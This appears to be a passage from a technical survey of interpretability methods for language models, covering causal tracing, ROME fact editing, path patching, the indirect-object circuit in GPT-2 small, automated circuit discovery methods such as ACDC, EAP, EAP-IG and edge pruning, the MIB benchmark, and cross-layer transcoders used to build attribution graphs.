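The researchers also tested whether the effect of a name-copying head such as 9.9 stays the same when an earlier head such as 8.6 changes. When they set the outputs of both heads, the copying head's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its usual size in a typical run. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, though a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

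The experiments treated the copying heads differently, which may explain why this result seems inconsistent with head 8.6's large interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the copying heads recompute their outputs after each patch, while Kadu and colleagues kept those outputs fixed. Together, the results suggest that the interaction arises mainly because head 8.6 changes what later heads write, and much less from how their outputs combine at the end. Path patching, explained in the next section, can separate such routes.

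### Causal tracing of facts

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues, who brought mediation analysis to language models, studied gender bias. Their prompt pairs differed by a single pronoun, and the NIE and PIE of attention heads were nearly equal, so they assumed there was no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-equality to the similarity of the prompts. They found a rank correlation of 0.603 on the gender-bias task, which shows that the assumption is much less safe for ranking heads than for estimating their effects.

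Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They called the method causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they

1. ran the model normally and saved its activations;
2. ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made it lose the answer "Seattle";
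3. repeated the noisy run with the clean activation restored at one token and layer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring earlier states, the lowest layers lost their effect, so information from those layers must have passed through the MLP blocks.

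"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and add them to the residual stream when the model processes the end of the subject's name. To test this, the paper introduced ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the vector for a subject produces a new fact. The edits worked well and carried over to other phrasings of the prompt.

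The concentration in the middle layers depends partly on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with another of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise to it. The clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Over a range of settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Meng and colleagues had also restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A high score for a window around layer 15 therefore measures the combined effect of those layers and is weak evidence about layer 15 alone.

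### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating a fact by causal tracing gives little help in choosing which layer to edit. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the paper compared a layer's tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

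ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, because its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tracing never explained more than about 3 per cent of additional variation even when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It explained the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that causal tracing uses.

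These results show that a fact's tracing effect doesn't indicate which layer to edit. A successful edit at layer 6 also doesn't support the original claim that the fact was stored there, since an edit far from the traced location works just as well.

Despite these results, causal tracing could still be right about where information flows. Tracing finds activations that are sufficient to restore an answer after the model has lost information about the subject, whereas editing finds weights that can be changed to produce a new answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong change at one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, although ROME also works well outside that range. Causal tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject as important, and edits there work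 better on average than at other tokens.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. Both papers compare averages for each layer, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps with editing that fact.

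Tracing may not give a stable answer even for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. For example, *Moir* (2026) averages over 100 prompts to select a range of layers for each model. An average is a reasonable starting point, but trying the edits at several layers shows directly where they work best.

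### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Like the content-matched control, patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object sentence, which the examples here adapt to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corrupted names | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is right, and its position |
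| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is right, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Tom | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

They recommend small changes to the prompts for exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, the prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute. The results also depend heavily on which tokens are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, but almost always found all three when they corrupted the first mention of both names.

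They recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise, because noise puts the model in states that never occur in training. On normal sentences, the name-copying heads gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they gave 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name-copying heads, including head 8.6, gave a recovery score of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, because noise had damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. Noise is still useful when no replacement has the same number of tokens.

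### Choosing the metric

Measuring effects as changes in probability exaggerates some and hides others. If a component raises one token's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, that token's probability can rise from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent or from 30 to 76 per cent. When denoising, probability can also miss harmful components, which make the correct answer less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name for the original prompt had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of their threshold for detection. They did detect the head using logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

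Accuracy is worse for exploring because it changes only when the top answer does. If ten heads each contribute a little, only the one that happens to change the top answer appears to matter. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one. It detects both helpful and harmful components, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. However, a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. The corrupted run favours "John", so a patch that merely destroys the model's ability to choose between the names moves the logit difference from −3.5 towards 0. In the invented example, reaching 0 would give a recovery score of 0.5, higher than the real head's 0.4. Checking the two logits separately helps to distinguish these cases.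 Patching the real head raised the "Mary" logit by 1.5 and lowered the "John" logit by 1.3, whereas a patch that only lowers "John" has not restored the right answer.

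## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Patching a whole component measures all of its effects at once. Head 8.6 strongly affects the indirect-object task, but patching its output changes the input of every later layer, so the result doesn't show which later components pass the effect on. To find out, analysts patch individual connections. The components and connections that turn out to matter form a subgraph of the network, called a circuit, and analysts propose that this circuit produces the behaviour.

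### Edges and path patching

An edge connects a component to a later one that reads its output. Every component in a transformer reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so almost every pair of components in different layers has an edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

To ablate the edge from $u$ to $v$, the analyst replaces $u$'s term in the input to $v$ with its value from the corrupted run, and leaves what $u$ sends to other components alone. The input to $v$ is then

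$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run, and $i_e$ is 1 for edges that the analyst keeps and 0 for the rest.

Take a network with $A = X$, $B = 3A$ and $Y = A + B$, where $X$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patched in the clean run | $Y$ | Drop |
|---|---|---|
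| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| $A$, everywhere | 0 | 4 |
| Only the edge from $A$ to $Y$ | 3 | 1 |
| Only the edge from $A$ to $B$ | 1 | 3 |

Three quarters of $A$'s effect goes through $B$, which patching $A$ alone wouldn't reveal.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one attention head (the sender) affects chosen receivers without going through any other head. The receivers can be inputs to later heads or the final residual stream. The procedure is to

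1. run the network on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt, and save the activations from both runs;
2. run the original prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output fixed at its original value, while MLP blocks and layer normalisation compute as usual;
3. save the values that reach the receivers in this run;
4. run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receivers with the saved values, and let everything after them compute as usual;
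5. compare the logit difference with that of the normal run, averaged over many pairs of prompts.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route through them. The receiver can also be just one part of a head, such as its queries or values. A head sets its attention weights by matching a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position up to and including it, then uses those weights to average vectors called values. Patching a path into the queries therefore tests whether the sender affects where the receiver attends, and patching a path into the values tests whether the sender affects what the receiver copies.

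### The indirect-object circuit

A simple way to complete the sentence about Mary and John is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards to find heads that roughly carry out these steps. Their corrupted sentences had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table lists the 26 heads by group, in the order the groups were found.

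| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry information from the second "John" to the last token, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
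| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues began the search with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching the name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching the negative name movers raised it. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

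Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as receivers, since queries determine where the heads attend. Four heads had a large effect. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

These S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested both by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and let $t$ be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name and −1 if it is for the other name. The results fitted

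$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

Wang and colleagues then patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Researchers already knew that, in repeated sequences, induction heads help to predict that B will follow A if it did so earlier. In this circuit, their output instead helps to signal the position of the first "John". The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which the team found by patching paths into the induction heads' keys.

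If the model detects a repeated name, as this account claims, it should fail more often when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The result supports the claim that the model detects repetition, although someone could have guessed this weakness without knowing the circuit.

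The circuit explains how attention heads move information about names, but not what the MLP blocks contribute. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLP blocks intact, although the model can't do the task if every block after the first is removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after ablating every head outside $C$. They used mean ablation, averaging over the three-name sentences, which keep the original sentence's grammar but not its repeated name.

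- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: the two remain similar after the same damage, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit.
- Minimality: every component $v$ in the circuit matters in some setting, so there is a set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

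The "or" network shows why faithfulness is not enough. With an input of 1, the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 1, as the whole network does, so it is perfectly faithful. But when $A is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1, so the circuit isn't complete. The circuit $\{A, B\}$ is complete. Removing either node alone from it doesn't change the output, but once $B$ is gone, removing $A$ changes the output from 1 to 0. This is why the definition of minimality includes $K$.

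The indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, with a faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The results for completeness were mixed. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. They couldn't test every set, so they also searched for sets with large gaps by adding one head at a time to $K$, and found gaps of up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation. The circuit evidently leaves out something relevant in the model, but this test doesn't identify what it is.

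A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of them was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete, even though it would be the better circuit by faithfulness alone.

### Pruning edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which heads to follow at each step. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this stage with an algorithm called ACDC. The analyst still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the type of component and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then

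1. starts with the full graph $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$, and orders the components from output to input;
2. takes an edge into the current component and ablates it, along with all the edges it has already removed, to get $H_{new}$;
3. removes the edge permanently if $D(G \| H_{new}) - D(G \| H) < \tau$, where $D$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's output;
4. moves on to the next component once it has tested every edge into the current one.

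On the "or" network, ACDC might test the edge from $A$ first. Removing that edge does not change the output, so ACDC drops it and must then keep the edge from $B$. If it tested the edge from $B$ first, it would keep the edge from $A$ instead. Both circuits are faithful but incomplete. Conmy and colleagues found that the testing order affected the result in one of their experiments.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Its results depended heavily on the settings. With corrupted activations it did badly on two small transformers compiled from known programs, but with zero ablation it recovered their circuits perfectly. It also tends to miss components that lower the model's preference for the right answer. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference,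 and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

ACDC needs a run over the data for every edge. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduced the computation needed for a similar automated search based on path patching, in which heads with unusually large effects become the next receivers. They first discarded heads that a fast pruning method rated as unimportant, based partly on how little their activations differed between clean and corrupted prompts. This cut the search's computation by 60 to 93 per cent. Pruning alone worked less well, because it needed more heads to reach the same performance.

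### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It uses the same kind of shortcut as Mozer and Smolensky's estimate from the 1980s, multiplying a change in activation by a derivative:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_v},$$

where $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to obtain the activations, and one backward pass to obtain all the derivatives. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

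*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. EAP's estimates were nonetheless poor, explaining only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact patching effects on a task about completing Python documentation. Rough estimates can still rank the most important edges near the top, so Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

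EAP fails when a unit is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input hardly change its output. Suppose an attention weight is $\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $s$ measures how well a query matches a key. Let the logit difference be $10\sigma(s)$, with $s = 6$ in the clean run and $s = -2$ in the corrupted run. Patching lowers the logit difference from 9.98 to 1.19, a drop of 8.78. But the derivative at $s = 6$ is only 0.0247, so the estimated change is

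$$(-2 - 6) \times 0.0247 = -0.20.$$

EAP would report about 2 per cent of the true effect and probably leave the edge out.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, uses

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial\, \text{input}_v},$$

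where $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. With $m = 5$, their usual choice, and $s$ changing in equal steps, the derivatives in the example are 2.40, 1.78, 0.54, 0.12 and 0.02. Their average is 0.973, which gives an estimate of −7.79, close to the true −8.78. The cost is about five times that of EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which EAP can't use, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run and all its derivatives there are zero.

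On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to an essential edge, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP block. On the indirect-object task, however, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching quickly exceeded 80 per cent.

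Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by how much it overlaps with another. The circuits for naming a word's category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61 per cent of the performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovered only 20 per cent on the category task. Overlap counts every component equally, even though losing certain edges can disable the whole circuit.

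Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed AtP\*, a method that improves attribution for single components in models too large for exhaustive patching. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One of the method's two corrections applies to queries and keys. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses derivatives only for what comes after. In the saturation example, it multiplies the true change in the weight, −0.878, by a derivative of 10 and gives exactly −8.78. Applying this correction to all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

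The other correction is for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the neuron's estimate rises to 5, which raises the average and makes the neuron less likely to be missed.

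Kramár and colleagues then actually patched the highest-ranked components. This catches components that the estimate wrongly ranked near the top, but not important ones that it ranked near the bottom. To limit that risk, they patched random groups of the remaining components and calculated an upper bound on the effects they might have missed. In models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and the attention correction accounted for most of the further improvement on attention heads.

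### Learning which edges to keep

All the gradient methods above score edges separately, which can go wrong, as the results on joint ablation show. Edge pruning instead learns the whole circuit together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gave every edge a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The mask replaces $i_e$ in the formula for ablating an edge, so an edge with a mask of 0.7 carries 70 per cent of the clean activation and 30 per cent of the corrupted one. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to that of the original model while pushing most masks to zero. At the end, the analyst rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

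Edge pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small for a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates. The circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.88 million edges. They asked the model to evaluate logical expressions, either after an instruction or after a few worked examples. In each case, a circuit with about 0.04 per cent of the edges (some 1,500) matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7 per cent of the smaller one's edges, which suggests that the model solves both versions in a similar way.

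Edge pruning needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted activations, so the program must store every earlier output separately. A search that directly optimises the output can also find a circuit that doesn't exist. When Conmy and colleagues tested an older mask method on networks with reset weights, which had no trained mechanism to find, the method could still partly reproduce the networks' outputs.

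| Method | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Two more runs for each sender and set of receivers | Misses routes that matter only when others are missing |
| ACDC | One run per edge | Depends on the threshold, the order and the replacement value |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Misses saturated units |
| EAP-IG | About five times the cost of EAP | Still scores edges separately |
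| AtP\* | One backward pass per layer, then one run for each component checked | Misses important components with low estimates |
| Edge pruning | A training run with high memory use | Can match the output without finding the mechanism |

### How the methods compare

Researchers long compared these methods on different tasks and with different measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a common benchmark, with fixed pairs of prompts for four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Faithfulness on this benchmark is a ratio,

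$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. To avoid favouring one circuit size, the benchmark measures $f$ for circuits with between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

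CPR (circuit performance ratio) is high for circuits that perform the task well, while CMD (circuit-model distance) is low for circuits that match the model. A method that leaves out negative name movers might find circuits with $f = 1.5$ at every size. Its CPR would be 1.5, better than the model's, but its CMD would be 0.5 instead of the ideal 0. This table gives the CMD for several methods, all with corrupted activations as replacement values.

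| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
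| Integrated gradients for whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average, but its lead over EAP was small or absent on several tasks. Selecting whole components did worse than selecting edges, because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Most surprisingly, exact patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps partly because Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples. Exact patching also measures each edge's effect in an otherwise intact model, whereas the benchmark ablates thousands of edges together.

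Corrupted activations also worked better than mean or optimal ablation as replacement values during the search. This was expected because the benchmark also uses corrupted activations to test the finished circuits, so the result is only weak evidence against optimal ablation.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task was a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods submitted by three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning initialised with EAP-IG scores. On the indirect-object task, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. The team tested this combination only on these two small models.

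Another team noticed that the same edge could help on some prompts and do harm on others. They resampled the training prompts many times, kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign, and chose the circuit's edges jointly instead of one by one. This brought CMD on the indirect-object task down to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. The results Arad and colleagues report are uneven, although they write that all the submissions performed especially well. The same filtering method scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09. The third team's method, which scores complete paths from input to output, did very well on GPT-2 small but reached only 0.57 on Qwen, not much better than random scores.

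*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) drops the assumption behind these methods that edges or components act separately. It introduces JuntaLearner, a training algorithm that takes interactions into account during the search.

The other assumption is that a model solves every prompt in a task in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods average each edge's score over all prompts without testing this assumption. Suppose that edge $p$ has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the others, while edge $q$ has the opposite pattern. Both average 1, so a standard method puts them in one circuit, although the model never uses them together.

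*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits for individual prompts instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts with a circuit for each prompt, made up of the highest-scoring 1 to 30 per cent of components, then builds a circuit for the task from the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the prompts. In the example, a threshold of 50 per cent keeps both edges and one of 60 per cent keeps neither, so only the circuits for individual prompts show that there are two mechanisms. Attribution graphs, which trace features instead of heads and MLP blocks, also describe one prompt at a time.

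## Building causal graphs from interpretable features

A search algorithm can find a circuit without showing what any of its parts do. Wang and colleagues needed many further experiments to establish that head 9.9 copies names. So researchers have also tried to build causal graphs in which every node already stands for something a person can recognise, such as a wolf's head or the state of Texas.

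### Early graphs of image classifiers

The first attempts to build these graphs were on image classifiers. These networks consist mainly of filters, each a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to map where a particular pattern occurs.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, trained autoencoders to compress a classifier's activations into a few concepts that people could recognise in pictures. They used these concepts as nodes and took the edges from a Bayesian causal model, which gives the probability of each variable's values given those of its parents. Narendra and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, used the filters themselves as nodes. They estimated equations linking the filters in one layer to those in the next, then ranked the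 filters by the predicted effect of removing each one. Both methods estimate relationships that the network's weights already determine exactly, so the graph can misrepresent the network even when its nodes are well chosen.

In 2024, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, avoided this by intervening on the connections. Their method starts from one class, such as "white wolf", and works backwards:

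1. For each neuron or filter in the layer below, cut its connections to the nodes already in the graph.
2. Record how much the class score changes on many images of that class.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average change differs from zero, at a significance level of 0.05.
4. Keep the nodes whose removal lowers the score, and repeat the procedure one layer down with these as the targets.

If cutting one filter's connections changes the score by −2.0 on average, with a standard error of 0.5, the ratio of the average to the standard error is −4, and the filter stays in the graph. A filter with an average change of −0.3 and the same standard error has a ratio of −0.6 and is removed.

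In four classifiers trained on ImageNet, masking less than 20 per cent of a class's most important nodes sharply lowered accuracy on that class. Ahmad and colleagues also repeated the search 1,000 times, weakening the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and 98 to 100 per cent of the nodes appeared every time. This stability is less impressive than it looks, because in the last layer the score is a linear function of each connection. Halving a connection instead of cutting it therefore halves both the average change and its standard error, so the t-test gives the same result. Even a very small effect can also be statistically significant if there are enough images.

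The nodes in these graphs are still filters, and an analyst has to guess what each one represents from the image regions it responds to. Ahmad and colleagues say the method is for experts and isn't designed to extract abstractions that other people could interpret.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

Sparse autoencoders made it possible to use features as nodes in causal graphs of language models, but each autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the network. The MLP blocks between these points are nonlinear, which makes it hard to say how much one feature contributes to another. A transcoder solves this by replacing the MLP block. It computes a small number of active features from the block's input and uses them to predict the block's output.

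At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

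The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised prediction error was about 11.5 per cent. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

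Replacing all the MLP blocks with their transcoders gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, this match rate means that the replacement model often fails to reproduce the behaviour that an analyst wants to explain.

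Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the model to each prompt. They add an error term to every MLP output, equal to the transcoder's reconstruction error there, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. This produces a local replacement model, whose output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the transcoders were useless.

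### Calculating an edge

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the activations of earlier features, so the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

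$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source's position to the target's.

Take a residual stream with only two numbers. The source is in layer 1 and has an activation of 2. It writes in the direction (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 1) at layer 2. The target is in layer 3, at a later token, with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.2). One attention head in layer 3 connects the two tokens. It gives the source's token a weight of 0.5 and copies its vector unchanged. The edge is

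$$2 \times 0.5 \times \big[(1,0)\cdot(0.6,0.2) + (0.5,1)\cdot(0.6,0.2)\big] = 2 \times 0.5 \times (0.6 + 0.5) = 1.1.$$

Suppose the target also receives 0.7 from a token, −0.3 from another feature and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is then 2.0, and if its threshold is 1.5, its activation is 2.0. Unlike the estimates from edge attribution patching, these edges add up exactly to the target's input, although only in the local replacement model.

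A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

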